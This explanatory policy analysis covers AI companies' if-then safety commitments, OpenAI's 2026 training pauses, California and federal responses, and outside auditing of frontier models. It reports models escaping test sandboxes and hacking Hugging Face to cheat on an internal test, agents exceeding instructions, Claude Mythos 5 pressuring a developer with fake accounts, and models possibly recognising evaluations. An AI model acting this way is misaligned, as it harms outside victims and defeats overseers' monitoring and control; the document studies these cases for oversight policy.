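The main reason Anthropic gives is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one developer stopped while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic adds that it had hoped to use each threshold to rally other companies and governments. The evidence was too ambiguous for that, and the US government had shifted its focus toward competitiveness and growth. A single company also can't put some of the highest safeguards in place on its own. RAND considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and expects that achieving it will take help from the national security community.

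In his defense, Karnofsky also reports that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to be ready by then without a pause, possibly one lasting years. Given that prospect, he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the company's models lacked the capabilities in question, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. He also argues that an unreachable goal motivates people poorly. In his view, the jailbreak work succeeded because the target was ambitious but achievable, whereas preparing for ASL-4 felt like a choice between long shots and routine improvements.

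He also doubts that a pause would have worked as a warning. Anthropic expected to spend a long time in a "grey zone", unable to show that the risk was low or to convince others that it was high. Nine months after activating ASL-3, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk it had guarded against was high. He thinks stopping in those conditions would have made the company look alarmist and encouraged its competitors.

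Critics responded in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told them on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. On this view, a pause had always depended on whether the leadership thought it was a good idea, since the leadership could otherwise rewrite the policy, and a company is not committed to anything it can change at any time. Another commenter said the change broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. He also pointed out that his earlier writing had always discussed escape clauses.

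The record partly supports both sides. The escape clause was public, so nobody who studied the policy should have taken the promise as unconditional. But Anthropic removed the promise instead of using the clause, which would have required it to acknowledge the danger and lobby for regulation. Karnofsky also says he had been pushing for the change since February 2025, three months before version 2.2 repeated the words "we will pause training". Readers of that version could not have known that the person working full-time on the policy already wanted to drop the promise.

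Outside opinion was mixed. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded such commitments are worthless. GovAI's researchers were negative at first but became more positive. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company won't keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which cover some models that it uses only internally. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risk from other companies' models, its board and an oversight trust must approve the report. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them. The researchers also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the added transparency, and they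 argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

### Why each company wants an escape clause

A simple example shows the incentive. Companies A and B have equally good models that are about to cross a threshold, and neither has the safeguards ready. Each can wait or continue. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for each company, counting its profits and its share of the danger.

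| | B waits | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A continues** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by continuing, whether B waits (5 against 3) or continues (1 against 0). B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. A company that keeps a promise to wait while the other continues gets 0, the worst score in the table.

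An escape clause protects the company from that outcome, because it can resume once it sees the other continuing, and so get about 1. In principle, if both companies had such clauses, the clauses could even keep both of them paused. If each company could see immediately what the other was doing, A could no longer get 5 by continuing, because B would resume too. A would then get 3 by waiting and 1 by continuing, so it would wait.

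A company can't see what its rivals are doing internally. If each company has a 20 percent chance of concluding, rightly or wrongly, that a competitor is going ahead, a pause between two companies has a 64 percent chance of lasting (0.8 × 0.8). Among five companies the chance falls to 33 percent, and the first to resume gives the others a reason to follow. The wording of the clause affects these odds. OpenAI's applies after a rival has released a risky system, which outsiders can observe. Anthropic's old clause could apply when a rival was merely "on track" to pass a threshold, which is much easier to believe by mistake.

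Under version 3.0, Anthropic's promises to delay don't apply when it is unsure about its rivals. Under the old policy, the promise held unless the company decided that a rival's conduct justified an exception. Now one of the two promises applies only if there is strong evidence that all relevant competitors are being careful, and the other only if there is clear evidence that none is close behind. Karnofsky concedes that such evidence is very hard to get, especially about models that competitors use internally, and he expects these promises to do little good or harm.

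Karnofsky rejects the idea that AI companies face this kind of dilemma, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. If a company would rather race than join a pause that kept it in second place, no promise from the leader will change what it does. That makes the case for conditional promises between companies even weaker than the table suggests.

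A government can change the scores by imposing a 2.5-point penalty on any company that continues. If B waited, A would then get 2.5 by continuing and 3 by waiting. If B continued, A would get −1.5 by continuing and 0 by waiting. Waiting would be the better choice either way, and neither company would need to trust the other. Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion in version 3.0, writing that outside bodies overseeing all the leading developers would probably be the best way to put its recommendations into practice.

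### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Karnofsky predicted in February 2026 that no leading company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of an if-then commitment. OpenAI halted some of its most advanced work twice in the following months, but neither halt clearly contradicts his prediction.

The first pause followed a cyberattack by OpenAI's own AI on the AI startup Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) covered OpenAI's announcement of the pause on August 18. Some work stayed on hold longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many computing jobs would remain paused until the company had moved them to more secure systems.

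OpenAI also adopted a new stopping rule. Automated monitors are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the training run or test unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is an if-then commitment triggered by an incident, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computation needed during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

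As that title indicates, a capability threshold also played some part. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards while it is still in development, so the threshold may have influenced how strict the new controls were. But the halt came after an attack, whereas a capability trigger that worked as intended would have brought in the controls beforehand. OpenAI seems to have found the framework out of date. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it because most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

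The cause of the second pause is clearer. On September 20, an AI agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that this could not happen and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it stopped the affected run and then decided to pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided on the wider pause hours after disclosing, on September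 25, that it was reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites.

Even so, OpenAI attributed the pause to the September 20 incident, which disproved one of its assumptions, and mentioned no capability threshold. Pausing when an assumption fails is still a conditional way of working, and arguably a useful one, since a failed assumption is easier to recognize than a dangerous level of capability. However, OpenAI itself chose to extend the pause beyond the affected run, and no published rule appears to have required the extension.

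Anthropic did not pause when OpenAI did. In August, Axios reported Anthropic's argument that its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behavior that might call for a pause. This argument is hard to accept without outside evidence, because eWeek noted that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases in which their models got into real organizations' systems during tests. The federal government gave neither Anthropic nor OpenAI a reason to expect its rivals would have to stop. In September, Condon quoted President Trump as saying the US would not be "putting on brakes".

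The two pauses were also much less disruptive than the one Anthropic had wanted to avoid. OpenAI had specific faults to repair, and its August pause had lasted two weeks, while Karnofsky thought that meeting the ASL-4 standard might take years. A company can pause briefly for repairs without falling behind its competitors. OpenAI also decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. It told the Associated Press that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to have to pause again.

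## Whether evidence from disclosure has led to binding rules

If companies decide when to stop and when to resume, only a government can make a trigger binding. The American state laws passed so far mostly require disclosure. Their supporters defend them as a first step, arguing that lawmakers will learn about the dangers from disclosures and then write stricter rules to address them. This theory had its first serious test in 2026.

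### The theory as Amodei stated it

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains how disclosure was meant to lead to binding rules. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or cause great harm on its own, but not what form these dangers would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law written then could easily have created pointless paperwork while missing the worst risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Once the risks were clearer, lawmakers could use that evidence to "precisely target the most concerning risks".

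For disclosure to lead to binding rules, it has to make a danger visible, enough influential people have to agree that the danger matters, and lawmakers have to pass a rule that binds developers.

An if-then commitment specifies in advance how much evidence is enough and what follows from it, but Amodei's theory leaves both open. In June he judged that it was time for binding rules, and proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He added that much tougher measures might be necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes. But he named no test result or event that would show when binding rules or the tougher measures were needed, so two people who accepted the theory in 2025 could still disagree in 2026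 about whether it was time for binding rules.

### How the evidence came out

Amodei's main evidence in June was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. He wrote that its hacking ability could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security, and he considered the model proof that AI models had become tools of strategic importance to countries.

This discovery is hard to credit to a disclosure law. SB 53 had been in force since January, but Anthropic had been testing its models under its own policy since 2023, and Amodei bases his case on the model itself, not on any report required by law. The law may have made Anthropic's account more careful, but the company would probably have told the public about Mythos anyway, and it had commercial reasons to do so. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Axios expected critics of the June essay to accuse Anthropic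 of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

The attack on Hugging Face is a clearer case. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a secure testing environment and broken into the startup's systems, reportedly to find information to help them cheat on an internal test. At a security conference in August, OpenAI staff revealed more details, including that the models had coordinated through message boards with no human involved (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

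SB 53 did not bring any of this to light. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack fell short of the law's reporting threshold. The likely reason is the law's definition of an incident. As Quiroz-Gutierrez summarizes it, companies generally have to report a loss of control or unauthorized access that leads to injuries or damage. Amodei later wrote that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Gomez and Machado found the same gap in other rules that apply only after somebody confirms harm. Lawmakers would particularly want to hear about an attack that shows a serious danger but does little damage, because they still have time to act on it. California left OpenAI to decide whether to disclose the attack. OpenAI did disclose it, although the attack had a victim outside the company and would have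 been hard to keep quiet.

Disclosure has also been unreliable where the law requires it. The advocacy group ARI pointed out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had released its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that these included assessments of the danger of losing control of a model, a danger that had made the news two months earlier.

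### Who changed their minds

The evidence persuaded some influential people, regardless of how it became public. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on August 21, 2026, a month after disclosing the attack, it asked California to make the law stricter. The proposed changes would require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

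In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than he had in June and gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. One was AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and the other was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents more capable but no better aligned than those in the attack could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. His plan began with outside evaluators working inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

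California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also changed course. In September he signed SB 813, which creates a way to certify independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. On September 18, in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he told state agencies to recommend stronger laws by mid-November. He asked them to consider placing outside evaluators in laboratories, independent checks of companies' safety frameworks, a "kill switch" for frontier models and a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report.

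Newsom had vetoed some of these ideas two years earlier. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributes the change to public alarm over the hacking incidents and over an Anthropic researcher who resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. This does not fit Amodei's theory very well. He expected lawmakers to learn from the evidence what to write, but California already had SB 1047, a text that included outside audits and a kill switch, and the evidence of 2026 mostly made politicians more willing to use it.

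The theory holds up better on incident reporting. Newsom's order called for a definition of reportable incidents that would cover the ones companies had recently disclosed. A real event had exposed a specific gap in the law, and the state set out to close it. The drafters of SB 53 did not have that event to work from in 2025. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also list better incident reporting among the things California still has to arrange.

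President Donald Trump did not agree. Kuang reports that he remained committed to speeding up AI development and called the talk of a slowdown a "conspiracy".

### The White House accord

The federal government had started to respond before the Hugging Face attack. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the order provides for classified benchmarks for AI models and a clearinghouse for information about AI-related cyber risks. Amodei welcomed it as an incremental step. The order's emphasis on hacking fits what Mythos had shown, but the timing alone does not prove that Mythos prompted it.

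The White House then worked with companies on a voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that officials had no plans to publish it, and a coalition letter of September 9, posted by ARI (2026), asked Trump to release it. Keeping the details of a hacking test secret may be sensible, but outsiders who cannot see the vetting process cannot learn from it or tell whether a bad result has any consequence. Amodei's theory relies on the public and the scientific community getting better information.

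On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the signatories accepted four layers of oversight and that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. Basu (2026) was more critical in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizing the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

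The six companies in the accord have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Because the accord is a set of promises, a company that missed a deadline would not be breaking a law.

Two weeks after the signing, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) discussed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that the White House and leading AI companies had released. The Joint Commitment is probably part of the accord or a companion to it, since the parties and timing match. Either way, it is also voluntary, so the legal position is the same. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a path toward self-regulation and considers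 it in many ways a positive step.

### California's recommendations

Under California's recommendations, published on November 18, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research.

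That cap is the part closest to an if-then commitment, because it ties a restriction to a specific capability. However, an official can choose whether to impose it.

Under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a laboratory with no revenue escapes the heavier duties. The recommendations also address this gap by making heavy spending on AI research enough to qualify a company as a large developer. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing, praised this change in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favorable reactions. In the same collection, Charlie Bullock of LawAI noted that the recommendations let the legislature decide who chooses and pays the verifiers.

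None of this is law yet. Newsom is about to leave office, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature, starting in January, on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. Becerra said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety". AVERI wanted the state to act sooner, through a special session or the governor's existing powers.

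Meanwhile, California has sued OpenAI, which required no new statute. Attorney General Rob Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on the company's lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), published on November 16. A court could therefore impose consequences for an attack that the state's AI safety law did not require OpenAI to report. But a judgment would come long after the attack, and a lawsuit over one company's conduct does not specify what safeguards other developers should have ready for their next models.

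### How long each step has taken

The lags in the table run to December 5, 2026. The lag for the Hugging Face attack starts on July 21, when *Fortune* reported OpenAI's disclosure.

| Evidence | Response | Time from evidence to response | Binding duty on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, in the months before June | Amodei's call for mandatory testing, June 10 | A few months at most | None after almost 6 months |
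| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's request for a stricter SB 53, August 21 | 1 month | None after 3.5 months |
| Hugging Face attack and others | Newsom's order, September 18 | 2 months | None; the order binds state agencies |
| The summer's incidents, among other pressures | White House accord, September 29 | Just over 2 months | None after 2 months; voluntary |
| Hugging Face attack and others | California's recommendations, November 18 | 4 months | None after half a month |

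Proposals came quickly, with a state government consulting experts and publishing a plan in four months. None of the proposals in the table has yet become a binding rule, and the law that Newsom signed in September shows how long that step can take. SB 813 allows the state to certify verifiers, but under his order the agency has until May 1, 2027, more than nine months after the attack became public, to post the application requirements and criteria. Posting them is only a step toward a duty to use a verifier. The deadline for the auditor registry is December 1, 2027.

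SB 53 offers a rough comparison. That light law took effect about half a year after Bommasani and colleagues published the report behind it in June 2025. If California followed the same calendar for a stricter law and signed it in September 2027, the law would take effect in January 2028, more than 17 months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Amodei's period of 6 to 12 months, counted from his September essay, ends in September 2027. A special session or an emergency bill could shorten the wait, while a lawsuit or a federal law that overrides state rules could lengthen it.

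### Tightening by design and tightening by bargaining

None of the responses in the table came from a clause that lawmakers had written in advance. Somebody had to propose each one, and it will need new negotiations before it binds a developer.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but according to an analysis for the California Assembly, its sponsors removed the requirement to meet opponents' concerns. The state is now proposing independent verification again, and the same opponents will have another chance to remove it. A drawback of relying on later bargaining is that, by the time the evidence arrives, companies know what a restriction would cost them and can fight it accordingly.

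Still, a clause written in advance can be badly timed. The audits would have begun more than three years from now, whatever models could do in the meantime. In Europe, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, less than two weeks after the news about Hugging Face. The AI Act had set that date years earlier, so the power would have taken effect then even if no model had ever attacked anyone. Both provisions were tied to dates; to respond to evidence without new bargaining, a law would have to specify what evidence triggers its rules.

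### What did the work

Transparency laws may have helped make these events possible. Because SB 53 already required safety frameworks and incident reports, California could propose outside verification of the frameworks and a broader definition of an incident without first having to argue that the state should regulate frontier AI at all. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a commitment because OpenAI had made one in public. The lack of a comparable federal disclosure law may also help explain why the federal government produced a voluntary accord while California produced a plan for mandatory standards. But the two governments also disagree about how much regulation AI needs, and that disagreement alone could explain the difference.

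The other reading is that incidents, lobbying and elections led to these measures. Neither Mythos nor the Hugging Face attack needed a legally required report to become known. Newsom acted after hacks, a resignation and weeks of public alarm, and after large companies had started asking for rules. His order and the accord both came before the November election, so it cannot explain them, but it will affect what happens to the recommendations.

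The second reading explains the timing much better, while the first explains some of the content of California's proposals. Disclosure laws seem to have made the next law easier to write once politicians wanted one, but they did little to make politicians want it. The events that persuaded them could easily have been worse.

Critics object that companies still define the response under either reading. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that each of his proposals benefits Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. Anthropic wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so the rule would cost its rivals more. Karpf would rather the government enforce existing law aggressively and hold companies liable for harm, as California's lawsuit now tries to do. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports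 a similar worry about OpenAI, which can absorb the cost of stricter security more easily than a smaller competitor.

Anthropic's record in 2026 partly supports Karpf. The draft bill that leaked in October would have required less than the company had proposed in June. In November, Amodei again outlined broader legislation, including risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace frontier development. Anthropic thus narrowed and then broadened its proposals within six months, although the evidence of danger had only grown.

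Amodei's defense is that companies can raise standards by example, in a "race to the top" where rivals copy a responsible practice because it attracts employees and customers. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and he writes that the White House accord then advocated similar steps for the whole industry. The example may well have helped, but it also shows how much the government's agenda can depend on what a leading company has already decided to do.

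A proposal that serves a company's interests can still be right, so it helps to check whether it addresses what went wrong. OpenAI's request does, because monitoring models during development directly targets the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack. California's recommendations are less open to Karpf's objection because the state, not the companies, would set the standards, and the outside experts who advised on them were three professors and a former White House digital chief who had once worked at Google and Twitter. The White House accord leaves far more to the companies, and its first deadline is December 31, before California's new governor takes office.

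## Enforcing triggers when developers test their own models

Six companies have promised to hire auditors by December 31 to check work that the companies have so far mostly done alone. A developer picks the model to test, runs the tests, decides whether the result crosses a threshold and writes the public report. It might lie about the result, and even an honest developer can miss a danger or understate it.

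Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of test sessions for cases in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems, and disclosed three. The search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of sessions that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these in August only because it was gathering records to share with METR, an outside organization, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Nothing suggests that Anthropic hid the fourth case.

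### How an honest test can go wrong

Companies train many versions of a model, and the one they test may differ from the one that customers or employees later use. The test date matters for the same reason. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on July 15, so its information was a month old when it came out.

Testers also have to decide how many times to run each test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 the same kind of hacking exercise 43 times, and the model went beyond what the exercise allowed in nine of them. At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had about a 31 percent chance of never seeing this behavior.

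The developer then has to interpret its threshold, which it may have changed. Anthropic's August report lists new versions of its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The new versions may well be better, but the company was revising its thresholds while judging its own models against them.

Even a sound judgment can mislead the public if the company withholds the evidence that casts doubt on it. A rule that applies only on release also leaves out models that stay inside the company. The most capable model in the August report was "Model 2", which Anthropic had not released.

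### Checking from outside

The easiest remedy is for developers to publish their test methods. Readers without access to the company can then check whether a test was too easy, whether the model had good tools, and whether the conclusion follows from the score. But they can't see results the company left out, and nobody should publish the details of a test about making weapons.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a deeper problem in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an outsider could prove false. A good score on a behavioral test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Cotra thinks outside groups can usefully check companies' claims, but worries that people are talking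 about "auditing" before the science can support it. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't help work out what the standards should be.

An outside team that tests the model again can catch mistakes and weak effort that the company's written account doesn't reveal. The team needs the same version of the model, usually without the filters that customers get, and enough computing power to try hard. If it reuses the company's test, it may also repeat the company's mistakes. If the company uses the model only internally, the team also needs an invitation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part.

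A government can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and doesn't depend on a developer for its income. AISI's testing of Mythos 5 exposed a danger but also did some harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine attempts, the model's actions affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

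Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Better training may have improved them, or they may have recognized that they were being tested. If they recognized the test, repeating it won't show why they behaved better, no matter who runs it. AISI also has no power to stop a release.

### Licensed verification organizations

The FRONTIER Act would give much of the checking to private organizations with a government license. An applicant must submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it will get developers to fix problems and how it will keep its methods up to date. The U.S. House of Representatives text allows a license only if the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security finds that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. A licensed organization can demand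 unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including for models that the developer uses only internally. If the developer restricts this access in any important way, the organization must disclose that in its report.

With that much access, an assessor could detect most of the failures described above, including a switch of versions or a favorable reading of a threshold. The main weakness is that the developer chooses its own assessor from the licensed organizations and, as the client, would presumably pay it. For the simpler yearly audit of whether a developer followed its framework, the bill forbids payment that depends on the result and bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. It leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed assessors to later regulations.

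Licensing reduces the danger of a market for lenient audits, which Charlie Bullock of LawAI saw in Anthropic's draft bill. Bullock has called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who quotes that remark, expects competition to help. He argues that good assessors build up a track record, no developer wants one known for being slow or incompetent, and a shoddy one loses its license.

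But a developer can dislike slow and incompetent assessors and still prefer a lenient one. Leniency won't show up quickly in track records either, because catastrophes are rare. If a badly protected model had a 1 percent chance per year of causing one, a lenient assessor would have a clean record after five years in about 95 percent of cases. The market would also be small, since probably only a handful of companies fall in the bill's top tier. An assessor that lost one client might therefore lose a large part of its income.

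The threat of losing the license is better designed. The Under Secretary must revoke an assessor's license if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. This gives assessors a reason to put their warnings on record, though it may also tempt them to pad their reports with minor ones. The license is especially important because the bill largely shields assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

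The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to check an earlier one. A stronger remedy would be for the government to assign assessors and pay them from a fee on all large developers, so that assessors couldn't win business by being lenient. Staffing would still be difficult, because AI companies want to hire the people who understand these models well enough to assess them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that one member of the writing group for their study of California's law has since moved to Anthropic, and one adviser to OpenAI.

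The licensing rules are due 180 days after the bill becomes law, and developers must hire an assessor a year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client. If officials used all the time they had, the hiring requirement would start at least 18 months after the bill became law.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a company as its own staff do, and can follow a model during training. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such a team ongoing access so the team could check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how models are trained. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving this access. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with others.

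The six-person METR team has Anthropic equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

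| | Verification organization under the FRONTIER Act | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | The developer, among license holders | Anthropic |
| Basis for access | A legal right to what the work reasonably requires | An agreement with the company |
| Who sees the findings | The government and the developer at once; the public gets a redacted version | The public, after any redactions Anthropic requires |
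| What follows a bad finding | The developer must respond in writing or face fines | Publicity |
| How the developer can end it | It can switch, but must always have one | It can withdraw the access |

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few people, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a company would probably have to decline to audit it.

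Money seems to be less of a problem. A speaker from Anthropic says in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that METR had no financial relationship with the company when it reviewed an earlier risk report in 2025. METR has also publicly contradicted Anthropic since Gyges wrote, which suggests that friendship hasn't stopped it from disagreeing. The objection about authority still stands, because no law obliges the company to act on what an embedded team learns, even though such a team can learn more than almost any inspector.

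### METR's review of October 2026

METR has examined Anthropic's August report twice, with very different access each time. The first review, published on October 20, covers misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. To support this rating, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably stop the most plausible kinds of harm.

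For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. METR agreed to do the review before Anthropic opened its offices to evaluators, under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

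METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR's Painter called this an inability argument, and such arguments get weaker as models become more capable. METR put less weight on the safeguards and on how Anthropic had trained the models. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR also could not establish that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the methods would often miss a high risk. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a high risk at 10 percent before seeing the report, and the company's methods give a verdict of "low" 95 percent of the time when the risk is low and 60 percent of the time when it is high. After a verdict of "low", the reader should still put the chance of a high risk at almost 7 percent.

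Examples that appear only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who had read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, even if everything in that version was true. They now know METR's conclusion, but they can't check the examples behind it.

METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers automated AI research and was published on November 5. METR had much deeper access for this review, including a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In May, METR had found in its *Review of “Risks from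 automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject.

This time the public saw less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep other developers from getting information that could speed up their work. That reason is plausible, since a rival would want details of how a company speeds up its research. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted material. Still, the evaluator's greater access did not give the public more evidence to check, because this review was published with large gaps, while the one with little access was published in full.

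METR's finding also shows that whether safeguards apply can depend on who has to be convinced. A finding of "plausible" would be enough to trigger them under a rule that applies safeguards whenever a qualified outsider can't rule out a crossing, but no such rule applied. The finding also came 16 weeks after the date on which the models were assessed, too late to affect any decision about releasing or using them in the meantime.

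### Employees, incident reports and false statements

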